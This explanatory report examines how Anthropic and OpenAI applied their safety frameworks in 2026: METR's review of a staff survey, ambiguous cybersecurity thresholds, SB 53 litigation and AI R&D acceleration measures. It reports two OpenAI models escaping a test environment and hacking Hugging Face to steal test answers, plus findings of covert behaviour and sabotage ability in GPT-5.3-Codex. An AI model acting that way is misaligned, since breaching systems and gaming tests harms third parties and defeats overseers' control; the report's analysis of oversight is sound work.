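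Anthropic had a reason to contact the five respondents, since several had given answers that were hard to reconcile. For instance, some said the model could replace a researcher but was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Checking such answers is good practice, but Anthropic could also have checked the other respondents, by looking for anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported an enormous gain in productivity. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups but not the conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it classed the problem as minor.

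The follow-ups did lead to an error in the Risk Report. One of the five people never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response with the negatives. The summary of METR's original review treats this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate tally would have been 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% after the follow-ups and one who had not answered. METR dropped the point from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also dropped a smaller complaint that the Risk Report made the result sound slightly stronger than it was by omitting the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding.

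METR thought the survey's framing might also have influenced respondents. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at stake, and its opening lines described it as a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which is leading wording. The statement of purpose, which referred to ruling the level "out or in", was more even-handed, and METR did not consider it inappropriate to mention the purpose. METR rated the framing a minor issue.

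It gave the same rating to the sample size. The method used earlier for test scores shows roughly what 16 people can establish. If they were a random sample of the technical staff, the five original dissenters would imply that between 14% and 56% of all staff would have dissented, and the final count of zero would imply a share below about 16%. The five follow-up conversations therefore changed the result far more than we would expect from chance in a sample of this size. Neither figure is the probability that the model was over the threshold, because colleagues who use the same model at the same company can all be wrong together.

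METR had a more basic doubt about whether people can accurately report AI's effect on their own work. The doubt came from its earlier trials of developer productivity, in which developers tended to overestimate how much AI sped them up. That error would push a survey toward "above". Newer data do not establish how large the error is now. METR (2026) considers the results of its follow-up study unreliable, partly because many developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. It believes the real speedup had probably grown by early 2026.

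Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even if the survey answers had been better. Anthropic inferred that the risk from automated research was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an explicit argument for this.

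The survey is good evidence that developers have wide discretion in close cases. Using a finer scale, surveying different staff or keeping the respondents' first answers could each have produced a less reassuring result. The survey is weaker evidence that Anthropic used its discretion to reach "below". The one-sided follow-ups and the wording of the table favored that verdict, but other choices favored "above". Anthropic asked what the model could do in three months with better tools, which is a stricter test than asking what it could already do. For its assessment as a whole, it used the highest score from any version of the model saved during training. It also published the five original answers in the system card, where critics could find them.

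### A weak argument and a verdict that was probably right

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite these objections. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original Risk Report alone. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of the model and by the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of science. Anthropic had also privately given METR more details about its internal use of the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

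Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February, so it can't have been a reason for it. Months of uneventful public use can show that a verdict was right, but only after release, when the public has already been exposed to any model wrongly judged below the threshold.

METR's agreement also covers less than the original determination. Fully automating research in key fields takes more ability than replacing an entry-level researcher, so a model could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold and still fit the description METR endorsed. Anthropic was less confident about this lower threshold. In the system card, it described a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold was unclear, and it thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross it.

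Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* separates the argument from the verdict in the same way. Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose, but that its process was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers for a future Opus 5. A survey that gives the same result whether staff see a 1% or a 40% chance that a model has reached the threshold will support the right verdict while models are far below it, but will give no warning as they approach it. METR suggested that Anthropic track measures that might change earlier, such as its algorithmic efficiency and its spending on research inputs.

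A mistake about whether Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold would have changed little in practice. The threshold required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write reports meeting the second requirement for every more capable model, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment about the threshold.

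## How vague wording leaves room for dispute, and OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds

While METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about evidence, OpenAI's two disputes with its critics in 2026 were largely about what its own safety framework meant. One was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. The other was about the models that broke into the AI model hosting company Hugging Face in July.

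### What High and Critical mean

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. Under the zero-day condition, it must be able to work without human help to find flaws that the software's makers don't know about and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the attack condition, it must be able to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

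Several of these words have more than one reasonable meaning:

| Wording | Tier | Reading that is easier to meet | Reading that is harder to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reasonably hardened targets" | High | networks with ordinary commercial defenses | networks whose defenders watch for intruders and respond |
| "all severity levels" | Critical, zero-day condition | exploits that vary in severity | at least one exploit of every grade, including the most severe |
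| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Critical, zero-day condition | several widely used products | a large share of the systems that run industry or the military |
| "novel strategies" | Critical, attack condition | a new combination of known methods | a method no attacker has used before |

OpenAI has given some guidance. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company's simulated networks did not yet count as hardened because they had no defenses or monitoring that might disrupt a model once someone noticed the attack. The framework lists new zero-days and new ways of controlling compromised computers as examples of novel operations.

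OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published in December 2025, made the boundary less clear. It described High models as able either to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion is easier than automating one, so the second criterion sets a lower bar than the framework does. The first comes close to the framework's definition of Critical. A model that wrote zero-day exploits for several well-defended systems would be High by the December description, but it might be Critical by the framework, depending on how many systems count as "many" and how severe the exploits were.

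### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had applied that tier's cyber safeguards to a release. Its framework calls for security controls and protection against misuse at this tier. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also calls for safeguards against harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions.

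The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had already explained its own reading in the system card, published with the model on 5 February. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that readers might think every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack.

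The layout of the table supports the critics' reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the column on harms, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities could get around the controls the company uses to track all other risks. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, limiting the misuse protections to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added autonomy there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had given the same reading ten months earlier, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind.

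The purpose of the table supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the company's stated procedure is to identify how a harm could plausibly occur and then choose safeguards against it. In the High cyber row, misalignment safeguards would address only the harm that involves long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that ability, there is arguably nothing for those safeguards to prevent.

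A second table in the framework, which covers abilities OpenAI is still studying, supports both readings. Under long-range autonomy, it proposes a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Because OpenAI put this proposal under autonomy, it may have had in mind a High rating combined with long-range autonomy. Taken literally, however, the sentence makes a High rating sufficient by itself, even for a model that is High only in biology.

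The critics' reading fits the framework's wording better, while OpenAI's plausibly describes what the company was trying to achieve. The choice between them mattered because nobody had good evidence about the model's autonomy. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but it would have had to do so in a safeguards report and persuade its Safety Advisory Group that the evidence was sufficient. Under OpenAI's reading, the company did not have to write a report unless it first found that the model had long-range autonomy.

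OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust tests nor a settled threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not definitively rule this ability out, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

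The system card has evidence for both positions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. OpenAI thought its results on simulated networks suggested better long-horizon autonomy. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. A model can work by itself for a long time and still be unable to complete a severe attack, so the hours of progress don't prove that OpenAI was wrong.

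OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on its tests not finding the ability, even though those tests were weak. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, the framework might have required the misalignment safeguards, even under OpenAI's own reading.

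OpenAI would also have struggled to meet that duty with the monitoring it had. It wrote that this monitoring reviewed internal use only after the fact, and so could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require. The company believed the monitoring did show a low tendency toward misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but non-zero rates of covert behavior in GPT-5.3-Codex and a greater ability to sabotage AI research than in earlier models. It noted that this greater ability may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of harm, although its tests were short and simulated.

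The Midas Project also argued that, even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI instead published its interpretation on the day of the release, settling the ambiguity in its own favor when outsiders no longer had a chance to object.

### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High. The other was a more capable, unreleased model.

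A Critical rating would have had much greater consequences. Under the framework, OpenAI would have had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement is loosely worded, since a company can specify a safeguard without putting it in place. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development.

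Nolan (2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models had crossed the threshold. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the system had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

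The incident does not clearly satisfy the zero-day condition. Johnston acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for doubt, because OpenAI might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system. It is also unclear whether the incident meets the requirement of "many" systems, because the models had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and into only one other company, a small sample of the world's critical systems.

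The case for the Critical tier is stronger under the attack condition, which mentions neither severity nor a number of systems. The models planned and completed the break-in at Hugging Face without anyone directing them to attack it. They used a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI gives new zero-days as an example of novel operations. Since a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, doubts about "all severity levels" would not be enough to rule out the Critical tier.

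OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were "hardened", because the framework doesn't define the word and some of the methods were ordinary. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials as well as the unknown flaw. California later alleged that OpenAI's test environment was "flawed and exploitable". If that is true, escaping from it is weaker evidence of Critical capability, which would help OpenAI defend the High rating even though the allegation hurts it in court.

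It can also be unclear which model to classify. The framework's definitions refer to what "a model" can do, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack. An attacker could also run hundreds of copies of a model, so it would be odd to ignore what they can do together. But the attack involved a stronger model as well as Sol, so its success doesn't show that Sol could have done it alone. OpenAI's High rating for Sol is therefore easier to defend than a High rating for the unreleased model would be.

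OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model met the Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not explain how the break-in had affected that assessment or name the unreleased model, but it said that Astra, whose results had prompted the announcement, was not involved in the break-in. Astra later became the first OpenAI model rated Critical, so neither model in the July incident could have received that rating earlier.

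OpenAI could have applied stricter safeguards without settling the classification, because the framework calls for them when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. It did take some steps of this kind, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed work to resume as it put new controls in place.

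The break-in also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that a High cyber model needs misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which makes it hard to argue that the model lacked it.

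Another phrase in the framework might still have given OpenAI a defense. The duty applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and the company could argue that an evaluation, even one with hundreds of agents, is a test rather than a deployment. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. This requirement applies whether or not a run counts as a deployment, and whether or not anyone has found long-range autonomy.

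### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The February dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a different AI safety bill (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

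The law requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also publish reports on their models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

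SB 53 lets the developer choose most of the framework's content. For example, the law requires thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low, since a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

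As enacted, the law sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A developer can be liable for breaking its own framework, making a prohibited statement, or failing to report an incident or publish a required document.

Whether a company can defend itself by pointing to its own interpretation depends on the alleged violation. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the attorney general sued OpenAI for stating that it had complied with its framework in February, the company could cite the ambiguity it identified to argue that its reading was honest and reasonable.

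The duty to comply with the framework has no equivalent exception. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework even if it had sincerely misread the framework, although its good faith might reduce the penalty. OpenAI would do better to argue that its reading is correct and that it therefore never broke the framework. No court appears to have decided how much weight to give a developer's account of its own intentions.

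SB 53 also requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI presented the note in its system card as a clarification. The rule did not apply if the note explained what the framework already meant, but critics could call the note a modification if it removed a duty that the framework had imposed.

These rules give developers a reason to write vaguely. A violation is easy to prove if a company has promised a particular safeguard at a particular test score, but the company can defend many different decisions if it has only promised "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" capabilities. The law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but does not require the promises to be precise.

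Developers can also choose which document contains their legal commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's rules. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation but included internal practices beyond what the law requires. By the time of the July break-in, OpenAI could therefore argue that a pledge in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development of Critical models, was voluntary unless it also appeared in the newer document. OpenAI could not have argued this in February, before the newer document existed.

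### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. No enforcement action over that release appears to have followed. OpenAI maintained that it was complying with SB 53.

After the Hugging Face break-in, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), his office did not mention SB 53, though it named two other California AI laws that it was ready to enforce, on chatbots for children and on toys.

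Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe development and testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

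OpenAI's policies still matter to the case. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the state alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had appropriate safeguards. Those paragraphs focus on promises about monitoring and secure test environments, which the state can try to disprove without settling what "all severity levels" means. They do not mention the Preparedness Framework or include an argument that a model was Critical.

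The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. The state could therefore try to use it to bring an SB 53 violation into the case. IBTimes UK says the unfair competition claim is about misleading safety statements and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and does not mention SB 53.

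The laws in the caption also offer different remedies from SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than the maximum under SB 53. But it wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 as enacted provides only for a civil penalty. The court has not ruled on any of the claims. It could find that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without deciding whether either of the July models was High or Critical.

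## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

Anthropic crosses its research threshold if AI doubles the pace at which the company's models improve. Answers about whether it had done so varied in 2026, even though a numerical threshold should leave less room for argument than OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, which contain no number and use phrases like "many hardened real-world critical systems". Anthropic said in August that it had not yet crossed the threshold. METR said on 5 November that it plausibly had, and five days later Anthropic said that it had, in an amendment to its share prospectus.

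### What counts as a doubling

Zinner sets out two ways to meet the threshold under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which caused the disagreement, is a doubling of the pace of progress, and it has four elements:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
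- The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic says it updated this threshold between its February and August risk reports, so the company used a different version when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 with its staff survey.

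In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes the pace of progress from the productivity of its researchers, and the two can differ enormously. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Kwa (2026) used firmer data, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. But if the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, Anthropic might well have crossed it before the August report.

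Much of a gain in productivity does not translate into faster AI progress. Coding is only part of research, experiments have to wait for computing power, and models also improve because developers train them with more computation and data. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, suggested that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Its rough guess is that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. On that split, if computation and data kept growing at their old rate, doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress to be 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before.

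Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first, so a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

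Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the models it had by 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, found noticeably less conviction in that rating because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic relied instead on leading indicators, measures that should change before the scores of finished models do, as METR (2026) had urged in its May review.

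According to Anthropic, the indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends up to July.

METR also read the unredacted version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

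A company working at 1.97 times the baseline pace makes about 11 days less than two years of progress in a year. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes that pace, but it describes 1.1 times the baseline just as accurately. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

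METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but noted that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". These statements are consistent, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% can find it plausible and still lean against it.

Whether 40% is enough depends on the standard of proof, which the words "observe or expect" do not specify. If Anthropic has to report its best guess, the July verdict is "below". If it has to rule out a crossing first, it could not have answered "below" in August. With the invented figures used earlier, a 40% chance would lead the developer to answer "below" and society to answer "above". METR calls the line an "early warning threshold", which favors a low cut-off, since a warning given only once a crossing is more likely than not would not come early.

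### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and worked only from documents and conversations.

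Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index, the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

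METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. One researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

The timing is some evidence that AI caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the speed-up appears to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's own automation index fits that date less well. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general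 instruction under human oversight. Nearly all of that growth came after the speed-up had begun. This is consistent with METR's view that other causes started the speed-up and AI later sustained it, although AI could also have had an effect before February by assisting researchers without leading the work.

An 80% share easily satisfies the policy's third element, which requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. It is less clear which baseline the pace must double. Suppose the pace is exactly twice the historical one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, hiring and other causes would still have raised the pace to 1.2 times the historical one, so the actual pace is only 1.67 times what it would have been without AI. The threshold would be 2.4 times the historical pace if Anthropic has to double both baselines, and 2 times if doubling the historical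 pace is enough. Critics and METR have mostly discussed the historical comparison.

### Why the data cannot separate 1.97 from 2

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 implies a standard error of roughly 16% and a nearly 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more.

Anthropic's private indicator is a separate measure, and its margin of error is not public. If the margin were similar, a central estimate of 1.97 would mean a 46% chance that the pace had doubled, and 2.03 would mean a 54% chance. Nobody would change a security plan over that difference, although the two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold.

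Collecting more data would not solve the problem soon enough to be useful. Reliably placing 1.97 below 2 would require a standard error about 20 times smaller, and therefore more than 400 times as many models, even if the errors in their scores were independent.

The choice of dates alone can change the result by more than the gap. Dating the last model in a 12-month trend one week later lowers the measured pace by about 2%. An analyst can date a model by the end of its training, its public release or, as METR found useful for unreleased models, the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. These dates can be weeks apart.

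The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the method of converting benchmark results into points. A capability index has no natural unit, so whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

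Some of the published estimates differ for other reasons:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's assessment | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku system card, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with Mythos as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |

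The trend depends heavily on which models are included. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, labeled Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's report. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but only people with access to their scores could have known this at the time.

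Ord, a philosopher, defends a version of the single-step reading. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-time gain. Allowing for that gain leaves an acceleration of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. That may be true, and METR did say that the redacted evidence strengthened its view, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence answers Ord's objection.

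The choice of baseline period can push the ratio in the same direction. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Rodriguez adds that the speed-up looks smaller when one compares Anthropic with its rivals instead of its own past. Epoch AI, which makes the original index, found strong evidence of faster progress across the industry. Its best-fitting curve gave a separate, steeper line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several other accelerating curves also fitted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. If Anthropic's fastest extended progress without much help from AI came from its first reasoning models, the policy's baseline should be that steeper period, and the ratio would fall.

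### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was completing its work. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it amended the warning to say that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

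Four days later, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the pace METR reported, together with AI's likely share in it, already satisfied the terms of the policy. She wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and said the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model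 as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic can expect to meet the threshold even if no existing model has caused it to do so, because the pace of progress depends on a series of models, including ones that do not exist yet. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year at baseline and 19 points over the past year. The observed acceleration is 1.9, which is below the threshold. If Anthropic expects its next models to add 23 points in the coming year, it expects an acceleration of 2.3, which meets the threshold because the wording includes "expect".

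Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which is a good reason to allow for expectations. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished and the resulting models may already be in use to develop their successors. A company that waited for a clear doubling in the scores would start its precautions late.

The same reasoning raises a question about August. The July version of the policy already contained the word "expect", and at 1.97 almost any forecast of further acceleration would have taken Anthropic past 2. Anthropic may have had grounds to expect none, because it thought its central estimate was probably too high. But its public report emphasized the acceleration so far, and outsiders do not know what it was forecasting in July. Because Anthropic based the November verdict on expectations, it also did not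 have to say whether or when the observed pace had doubled, and it could change its answer without conceding that the earlier one was wrong.

Anthropic had discretion over the baseline, the models, the dates, the share it attributed to AI, the forecast and how sure it needed to be. Its choices did not all favor the same verdict. The wording of the public August report made the threshold look further away than the private figures did. In November, the company declared that the threshold had been crossed, though outsiders could not have forced it to accept this. It based the decision on a part of the definition that only it had the data to apply.

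### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover the detailed description of the data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts of how future models will score. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where a redaction affected a finding. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

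The forecasts matter most for the November determination. Outsiders can argue about the observed pace because they know METR's estimate, its interval and the main objections to it. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Critics therefore could not show from public information that the determination came too early or too late.

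Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

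His argument is stronger for some material than for the rest. A description of a new training method could help a competitor. It is less clear how a competitor would benefit from knowing that Anthropic expects an acceleration of, say, 2.3 by the spring, although a precise forecast might reveal something about the company's plans.

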